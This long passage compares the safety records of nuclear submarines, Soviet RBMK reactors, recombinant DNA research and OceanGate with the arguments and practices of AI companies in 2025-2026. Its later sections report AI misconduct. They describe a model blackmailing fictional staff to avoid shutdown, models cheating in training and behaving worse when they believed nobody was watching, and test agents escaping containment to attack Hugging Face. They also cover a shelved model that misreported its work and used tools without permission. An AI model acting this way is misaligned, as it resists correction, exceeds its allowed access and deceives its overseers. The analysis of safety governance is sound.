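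In November 1960 a pipe joint failed on the submarine Barbel, and about eighteen tons of water entered before the crew could surface. The Thresher, built at the same yard, sank in April 1963 with all 129 people aboard. The inquiry could not establish the immediate cause, but investigators suspected that a seawater pipe had failed. They also thought the reactor had probably shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The count of reactor accidents leaves out this possible shutdown.

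Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine can keep the sea out and recover if it floods. The Navy limited how deep submarines could go until they were certified. Between 1915 and 1963 it had lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not been certified. Better designs and training must explain some of the improvement.

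The Columbia Accident Investigation Board praised both Navy programmes as models because they kept decisions about technical requirements away from managers with budgets and schedules to meet. A SUBSAFE manager who wanted to relax a rule needed approval from both the office responsible for the rule and the office that checked compliance. NASA waived its requirements more easily. Since 1996 the Navy had also taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its nuclear staff. The board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

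A good reputation can weaken outside scrutiny. After the Columbia board reported, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, studied what it could learn from the report. It left out Naval Reactors, one of its own programmes, because it already considered that programme's safety strong. The Columbia board had just criticised NASA for treating past success as evidence of safety.

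### Soviet faith in the peaceful atom

The Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to the electricity grid in 1954 and advertised it as the world's first atomic power station. Lenin had defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, so reactors fitted the official picture of the future. The historian Paul Josephson, in *Red Atom* (1999), calls this hope "atomic-powered communism". The physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov, one of its most influential promoters, directed the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear laboratory, and from 1975 also headed the Academy of Sciences.

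Aleksandrov was the scientific leader of the RBMK, a large reactor with graphite blocks and about 1,660 separate fuel channels. Soviet planners liked it because ordinary factories could make its parts, whereas only a few could forge the huge steel vessels that other designs needed. The Soviet Union was also building the VVER, which was closer to American designs and did not share the RBMK's worst faults. Soviet ideology was the same for both, so it can't explain why the RBMK was more dangerous.

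The RBMK's main weakness was that its chain reaction sped up when its cooling water turned to steam. In most power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction stops if the water is lost. In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water mostly cooled the fuel and absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so more were left to sustain the reaction. At low power the reaction could run away, because the extra heat made more steam, which sped it up further.

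The emergency shutdown had a related fault. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. If operators had pulled most of the rods out of the core, pressing the shutdown button first pushed graphite into the bottom of the core in place of water, which briefly increased the power there. The rods took about eighteen seconds to go all the way in.

### The warnings before 1986

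Specialists knew about these problems well before the disaster. In November 1975 a reactor of this type near Leningrad damaged some of its fuel in an accident that showed how unstable the core could be. Experts recommended changes, but other plants' operators learned little about what had happened. In 1983 engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the brief rise in power during shutdown. The designers wrote to the other plants about it and promised modifications, but these had not been made by April 1986. Vladimir Volkov, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, reportedly also warned his superiors about the reactor's faults, without result.

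In 1979 the KGB reported shoddy construction at Chernobyl to the Communist Party's leadership. A fuel channel ruptured in Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982, and the authorities kept that accident secret too. By the time of the 1986 disaster, all the RBMK reactors together had run for fewer than 100 reactor-years. Even an accident-free record of that length would have shown only that each reactor's chance of an accident was below about one in 33 a year, and RBMKs had already had accidents.

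Few of these warnings could reach anyone outside the programme. Newspapers could not report them, no citizen could sue, and no opposition party could demand the documents. The country had no state inspectorate dedicated to nuclear safety until 1983, and the new body had little power over the ministries that designed and ran reactors. Only limited public dissent was possible. In 1979 Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, co-wrote an article in the party journal *Kommunist* arguing against building many more stations in the crowded European part of the country. Aleksandrov publicly defended the existing policy, and construction continued.

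Production pressure also mattered. Chernobyl's fourth reactor entered service in the last days of December 1983, in time to count towards that year's plan, although staff had not yet succeeded in testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They were still attempting the test on 26 April 1986, with the reactor running at much lower power than the test required and too few control rods in the core. When an operator pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year.

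### Who took the blame for Chernobyl

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told an international meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl operators had broken a series of rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group relied heavily on that account in its first report, which introduced the term "safety culture". Its revised report, *INSAG-7* (1992), shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The group found that some of the supposed violations broke no rule. For example, the Soviet delegation had said that operating for long below a certain power was forbidden, but no such ban existed. The operators knew they had to keep a minimum number of control rods in the core, but nobody had told them that having too few could make the shutdown system itself dangerous.

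The group still criticised the operators, particularly for continuing the test in conditions nobody had planned for. But it also found that designers and regulators had lacked a safety culture, and that people in the programme apparently thought the conditions for the shutdown fault would never occur. By then a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years each, and no designer had stood trial. Susan Silbey objects that talk of safety culture blames the people with the least authority, which fits the phrase's first use rather well.

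Engineers later fitted extra neutron absorbers to the remaining RBMKs, enriched their fuel from 2 to 2.4 per cent and made the control rods move faster. They did most of this within a few years, and the reactors went on producing electricity. The government could therefore have acted on the warnings without giving up its vision. It is less clear why it didn't. Specialists may have had so much faith in atomic power that they thought the fault would never matter, but a ministry with no outside critics and a yearly target to meet could have put off the repairs without any such faith.

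### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They hoped to use this recombinant DNA to make medicines and improve crops. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger biologist at another laboratory, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

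In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other was joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Several signatories were leaders in the new field and expected great things of it. They made the request although there had been no accident and no law required it.

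About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that the greater an experiment's estimated danger, the stricter its precautions should be. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria crippled so that they could not survive outside. The American rules that followed allowed no more than about one cell in 100 million of a crippled strain to survive. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion cells, so a spill of that size could leave about ten survivors. That is why the rules combined crippled bacteria with physical barriers, and why the conference wanted to rule out a few experiments altogether.

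Many participants disliked the restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause. Joshua Lederberg feared that guidelines would become law, though five years earlier he had argued that the sponsors of untried nuclear technology should carry the burden of its risks. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could face expensive lawsuits if anyone in their laboratories fell ill, and according to several accounts, this session won over doubters. Self-interest therefore helps explain the agreement at Asilomar, but it explains the 1974 letter less well, because hardly anyone outside the field was then asking for controls.

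The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a large secret programme to use the new methods in weapons. Scientists drew up the precautions largely by themselves, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause.

### Guidelines instead of a law

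The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, and companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH punished some breaches. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and he lost much of his federal funding.

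Local government imposed a check that the scientists had not planned. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel contained no specialists in the field, but it had time and good information. It recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, a decision both sides could accept.

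Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. Biologists lobbied hard against them, and new evidence suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. Historians such as Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright have argued that the scientists kept control by defining the problem narrowly, as containing bacteria in a laboratory, which excluded wider questions about weapons, commerce and who should decide. The guidelines gave legislators a reason to wait, and the United States still has no general statute on recombinant DNA research.

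Berg later defended Asilomar by pointing out that researchers had done countless experiments without a known public health disaster. That record is reassuring about the technology, but it is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the experiments continued safely after most of the restrictions were lifted. Asilomar shows that enthusiasts can hold back before they know how large a danger is, but not how they would have behaved if the danger had proved real and the restrictions had delayed their work by ten years.

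### What differed between the programmes

OceanGate makes a useful fourth case, because its founder shared the danger with his passengers.

| Programme | Who could stop work | What happened to objectors | Who would be harmed | Would an accident end the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | The admiral and his representatives | Their dissent reached him in writing, but they could not challenge his authority | Crews living beside the reactor, and ports | Rickover thought it might |
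| Soviet RBMK | The ministries and institutes responsible for it | Their warnings stayed inside and changed little | Plant staff and the public | Not while accidents stayed secret |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists themselves, then the NIH and some cities | They led the pause | Laboratory staff, then perhaps the public | It might bring a ban |
| OceanGate | In practice, Stockton Rush | The company dismissed several | Passengers and Rush | Yes, and it did |

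Sharing the danger was not enough to make people careful, since Rush died in his own submersible. Fear for a programme's future was not enough either, because it can lead people to conceal evidence as well as to prevent accidents. Rickover's ambition gave him a reason for caution, because he knew that even a small accident would give his enemies an excuse to remove him and would delay nuclear propulsion for years. The AEC also feared what bad news could do to nuclear power, and it hid its worst accident estimate. Such concealment is easier when no outsider can demand to see the files.

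Differences in who could stop work fit the four safety records better. In the two careful programmes, someone other than the manager with a deadline could halt a job or withhold approval, and objections reached that person. Nobody outside the Soviet programme had that power over it, and at OceanGate, Rush dismissed the engineering director who had refused to give approval. But this explanation depends partly on Rickover's character, since he had the same concentrated authority as Rush and used it to replace welds that looked sound.

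Four programmes are too few to separate these influences, because four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways and the table covers at most four of them. The programmes also differed in how easily they could afford delays. Congress gave Rickover money and steady support, and biologists who deferred an experiment could usually do another one, whereas a Soviet plant manager who shut down a reactor missed his target. Belief varied too, since Rickover was more pessimistic than Aleksandrov and Berg's hopes were narrower. Historians also know these cases because they ended famously well or badly, which makes any pattern look clearer than it was. A fairer test would list every programme that had a grand vision and a dangerous technology, and record who could stop the work before looking up how many people died.

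## What AI leaders say they believe and how they argue from it

Several leaders of the AI industry have published long essays on whether the benefits of AI justify its risks, a kind of comparison that believers in a promised future rarely write down. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, wrote the best-known attack on slowing AI down.

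### Great hopes and open fears

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, create abundance and revive democracy. Altman, in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thought that with good governance, people could then in theory have anything else.

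Both men also describe dangers. Altman warned that a small fault in a system's goals, multiplied across hundreds of millions of users, could do great harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine fifty million people, all far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a competent security official would call this perhaps the most serious threat in a century. The dangers he listed included terrorists with biological weapons, dictators, mass unemployment and AI systems that turn on people, but he thought the odds of overcoming them were good.

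This openness separates AI leaders from most earlier engineering communities. The AEC hid its estimate that a reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, and Orion's physicists calculated cancer deaths inside a secret project. Amodei told the public that his company's model, Claude, had sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in an experiment where it was about to be shut down. In surveys, many AI researchers likewise say they are hopeful but still see a real chance of catastrophe.

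Andreessen shares the hopes but not the fears. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that more technology can solve any material problem and that the human population could easily reach 50 billion before it settles other planets. He denied being a utopian, saying that he takes people as they are and expects change to come at the margin. But the utopian writers Segal studied also considered themselves practical, and Andreessen's hopes and investments still fit the definition of techno-utopian belief.

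Andreessen also invokes the atomic hopes of the 1950s, quoting Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner who in 1953 called the splitting atom a "God-given instrument". He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology's sponsors should show it to be safe before they use it widely, for holding back nuclear power. His list of "patron saints" includes Richard Feynman, whom he quotes on the ignorance of experts. In the Challenger inquiry, though, the experts whose overconfidence Feynman exposed were the managers running the programme.

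### Delay costs lives

Most of the case for building powerful AI despite the danger rests on three arguments. Each depends partly on factual questions that evidence could settle, and people can use any of them to excuse almost any risk.

| Argument | What evidence could settle | What would excuse almost any risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives | How many lives AI would save, and how long a delay would postpone this | Counting the deaths from delay and ignoring the deaths from haste |
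| Someone will build it anyway | Whether rivals would really continue, and whether a careful company changes what they do | Treating one's own share of the danger as zero |
| Only powerful systems teach safety | Which faults appear only in powerful systems, and whether tests can find them | Always needing a stronger system to learn from |

Andreessen's version of the first argument is that AI will prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, so if it is slowed down, people will die whom it would have saved. He blames whoever slowed it down and calls such deaths "a form of murder". Amodei agrees that delay harms people and feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

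About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If AI could prevent one death in ten, a year's delay might lead to 6 million more deaths, which is a serious reason to hurry. The true number is probably lower, because a year without new models won't delay a cure by a year if the slow part is testing drugs on patients.

The same arithmetic can favour delay. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points also saves 6 million lives on average. A year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance by more than that. Even if AI could prevent every death on Earth, the threshold would rise only to 0.75 percentage points. The argument for haste therefore works only if AI can't cause a catastrophe or if extra time would do almost nothing to prevent one.

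Andreessen simply asserts that people's fears are unwarranted. He lists "existential risk", "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end, which are just as theoretical as the lives it could save. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* similarly objects that he calls deaths from delay murder but not deaths from a lack of oversight. His moral claim also covers too much. If failing to prevent a death is murder, an investor who backs a video game instead of a malaria drug is a murderer too.

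Fortune also doubted that anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. That doubt was reasonable in 2023, but by September 2026 Amodei wanted every leading company to improve its models more slowly, including the models scientists use. He thought an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, a slowdown would probably prevent far more deaths than it causes.

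### Someone will build it anyway

Amodei gave the fullest version of this argument in January 2026. He said the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. He concluded that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", and that the remaining choices were how to build it and who would be ahead.

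A careful company still has to show that it improves matters by joining in. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic does this through a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job there because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead strengthens this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

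Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 per cent without the careful company, and that its example makes rivals safer and lowers the chance to 8 per cent. The company also adds competition, which leaves everyone less time. If the lost time adds one percentage point, the chance is 9 per cent and the company has made the world safer, but if it adds three, the chance is 11 per cent and the world is worse off. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which case is more realistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to the top, and that its "top" is still woefully inadequate.

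The inevitability argument also doesn't depend on how large the danger is. If someone else will build the machine anyway, a company can reason that it adds nothing to the risk, whether the chance of disaster is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Every competitor can reason the same way, and if five companies each continue because they expect the other four to, together they make that expectation true.

People who rely on the premise may also continue as before when it turns out to be false. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had no serious project, Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed.

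Among companies, the premise that others would soon replace one that stopped is probably sound for now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. But by his figures, the American lead is also too short to provide the extra year or two he wants for safety research, unless China slows down too or loses access to advanced chips. His September plan includes both export controls and talks with China.

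Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the work will take much longer. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. His proposal would also test whether China would really carry on, which is an advantage even if his forecasts are wrong.

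Amodei has partly changed his mind about slowing AI development. In January he saw a path only to "a slight moderation", but eight months later he wrote that companies must slow down, though he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He treated the attack as a near miss that called for more caution, although it had hurt nobody. He had also written in January that stronger evidence might justify stronger action. His response shows that his belief had not stopped him from heeding warnings. However, he had presented the limit on slowing AI as a fact about technology and geopolitics, and it turned out to depend partly on what leaders like him were willing to propose.

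### Only powerful systems teach safety

Amodei also defends his earlier opposition to slowing down. He argues that AI models in 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, a company that wants to make AI safe needs powerful models and in practice has to build them.

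There is good evidence for part of this. Anthropic's researchers found that a model that cheated in training, after they had told it not to, behaved as if it had concluded that it was a bad person and became destructive in other ways. They fixed this by telling the model that cheating was allowed in training because it helped them find faults in the exercises. They probably could not have worked this out from theory alone. Wildavsky would have approved of this trial and error, which depends on errors being small enough to survive.

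Even so, the argument supports studying powerful models more than building stronger ones. If current models are a gold mine for safety researchers, they can keep learning from them without a new one. Outsiders can also study a company's models, as Amodei accepts when he asks every company to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. His comparison with bacteria is also too strong, because he says he was working on AI's risks in 2016, when models were far weaker than in 2023.

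The argument also has no natural stopping point, because at every level of capability a company can say that the important faults will appear only at the next one. Stronger models may be harder to learn from if they behave well only during tests. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered it to believe that nobody was evaluating it. In an October 2026 interview, Altman described how to contain superhuman models while testing them as an unsolved problem (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). If models can be too weak to teach much about safety and later too strong to test reliably, the useful period lies between the two, and a company that hurries will spend less time in it.

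Amodei also discounts some critics for their lack of experience. He writes that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily neat theories turn out wrong. He uses "doomerism" both for the belief that doom is inevitable and for a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He adds that many people have thought soberly about the risks for years, but the label still encourages readers to see a high estimate of danger as a symptom, much as Chauncey Starr's "nuclear hypochondriacs" did. Amodei wants legislation and outside testing, so he doesn't go as far as Howard Scott, who concluded that only the technically competent should redesign society. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, but the hobbits are trying to rouse Treebeard to act.

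### The TESCREAL account

Some critics think the industry's beliefs have older and uglier sources than these essays suggest. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, it stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and extropians were an optimistic, mostly libertarian branch of them. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass people and transform the world, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Rationalists are a largely online community devoted to better reasoning. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who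 may live in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of utopia, and that together they explain why the field pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task. They trace the vision to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human stock. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also connects the vision with wealthy backers, and mocks executives who promise utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars.

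Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They argue that engineers can test a machine built for a defined task because they can list what it should do and how it might fail, but nobody can write such a list for a system meant to do everything. General Electric's staff could not complete such a list even for a reactor, which has only one task. Amodei similarly warns that training may contain a vast number of traps that developers notice too late.

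The main objection to the acronym TESCREAL is that it lumps together people who disagree. Longtermists worry about human extinction, while Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies' slogans. Lifland expects superintelligence and wants to pause research on it. An ideology that includes both people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to stop it cannot explain why a company speeds up. Gebru and Torres can reply that both camps treat superhuman AI as the most important event in history and so agree about what deserves money and attention. That is a fair description, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the ideology drives the industry.

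The other objection is that a link between two people or movements doesn't show what anyone wants. Andreessen's patron saints include Filippo Marinetti, who founded the Italian Futurist movement and supported Fascism, but they also include Bertrand Russell, a lifelong campaigner against war, and Andy Warhol, so Marinetti's inclusion doesn't show that Andreessen has fascist sympathies. The history of an idea can help explain assumptions that its holders no longer notice. To show that eugenic ideas influence a particular decision at an AI company, though, a historian would need memos, letters or a pattern of choices that other motives can't explain. Many of the people who build AI probably have no view on cosmism.

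### What the essays can prove about motive

Executives write these essays for politicians, recruits, customers and investors, and they check what they publish. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement. Money was certainly at stake when he wrote the later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public in late October, five weeks before Part 2 appeared. A warning that one's product could end civilisation is an odd advertisement, but investors can also take it as a sign of how powerful the product is. Such warnings did not obviously hurt Anthropic, since Amodei notes that the company's value rose more than sixfold during a year in which it publicly disagreed with government policy. He also reports that its founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would be a larger sacrifice than publishing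 an essay if they keep the promise.

Altman's public statements have also shifted, at least in emphasis. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of an interview, he said in July 2026 that people who trade freedom for safety always lose in the long run. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI but asked for limits on how far it may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The two positions can be reconciled, because in July he was warning against a few people or companies controlling AI, and the proposed limits would bind all the leading companies, though enforcing them would still mean giving up some freedom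 for safety.

Private documents are better evidence, and one exists for the inevitability argument. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It records Altman's belief before the decision to start OpenAI, when he had no company to defend, but it contains some salesmanship because he was trying to interest a rich man in a new project. He was using the argument from the beginning, so OpenAI did not invent it later to excuse its conduct. No document can show whether he would have started the company without the argument.

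Published essays contain promises that outsiders can check. In Part 2 Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Both pledges contradict the idea that stopping is pointless because someone else will carry on. But Amodei's pledge depends on what Anthropic's own leaders come to believe, and they are among the people who would lose most by stopping.

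## How AI companies have handled hazards, dissent and outside checks

AI companies write most of the safety rules they follow and usually judge their own compliance. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on safety grounds, to their own disadvantage, so their leaders have acted on their warnings about AI. It is less clear who could make the companies hold back work again.

### Who sets the danger thresholds

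OpenAI's main rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, lists dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and sets the levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A group of the company's safety leaders reviews the evidence and advises executives, who decide whether to release the model. Since 2024 a board committee has also been able to delay a launch, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The committee, which OpenAI calls independent, is part of the company's own board, so it is not external oversight.

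California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework of this kind and keep to it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies, explains that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and can go beyond what the law requires. A company can also loosen its own rules on matters the law does not cover.

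OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety policies with competitors in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its 2023 safety policy, which was not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy it would consider a delay if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not help anyone, which follows the inevitability argument in its leader's essays.

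### The Hugging Face break-in and Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models. Separately, in August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, roughly, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

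OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covered.

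OpenAI had business reasons to act, since customers might not trust a company whose software attacks other companies. Even so, it responded much faster than NASA did when O-rings started coming back burnt. OpenAI stopped some of the work first, whereas NASA kept flying while it studied the damage.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It cited a simulation based on the July break-in, run with normal safeguards off, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none. It also reported that when testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol 59 per cent.

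At a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, an attacker who could make twenty independent attempts of the same kind would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The chance of a successful attack is a different figure, because filters and account checks may still stop the attacker. The people who judged how much protection was enough also had a product to launch.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

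OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two smaller models about two weeks later, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, called "breakneck". An improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

OpenAI scrapped the release of a new AI model over safety concerns, the Wall Street Journal reported (Zeff, 2026). The model completed difficult tasks better than earlier ones, but internal testers found that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

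GPT-6.1 Astra had to be shown to be safe, and nobody had to prove that it would cause a disaster. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, NASA officials expected engineers to prove that the seals would fail. OpenAI has not always seemed committed to putting the burden of proof on safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had accused it of "rewriting history" about GPT-2, a 2019 model that it had released in stages as a precaution. Brundage thought the company's new account favoured releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

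The commercial sacrifice was real but limited, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market and OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Safety and commercial interests also aligned, because a product that misrepresents its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The decision would be harder if customers loved a model that the safety staff distrusted.

### Anthropic's six weeks

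In August, after OpenAI paused some training, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

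At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make its successors more capable. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

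Lifland and his fellow forecasters estimated that the pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they thought their model somewhat underestimated the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so a run that starts six weeks late can use better methods. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development, they expected it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which in their model would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months.

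Six weeks spent on security could stop a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have without the delay, and the forecast does not measure that benefit. It does cast some doubt on how much Anthropic gave up. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If the lost time comes to a few days of progress, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks suggests.

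### Resignations and exit agreements at OpenAI

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the first half of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence the company would behave responsibly in trying to build AI with general human abilities. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on how to control AI more capable than people, resigned in May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, a complaint more about production pressure than ideology. Leike soon joined Anthropic. Like Alvin Weinberg, he objected to how his employer was developing the technology but kept working on it.

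That month Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the clause, and that the company had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then released former staff from the terms. Anthropic later acknowledged similar restrictions in some of its own severance agreements and released the people who had signed them.

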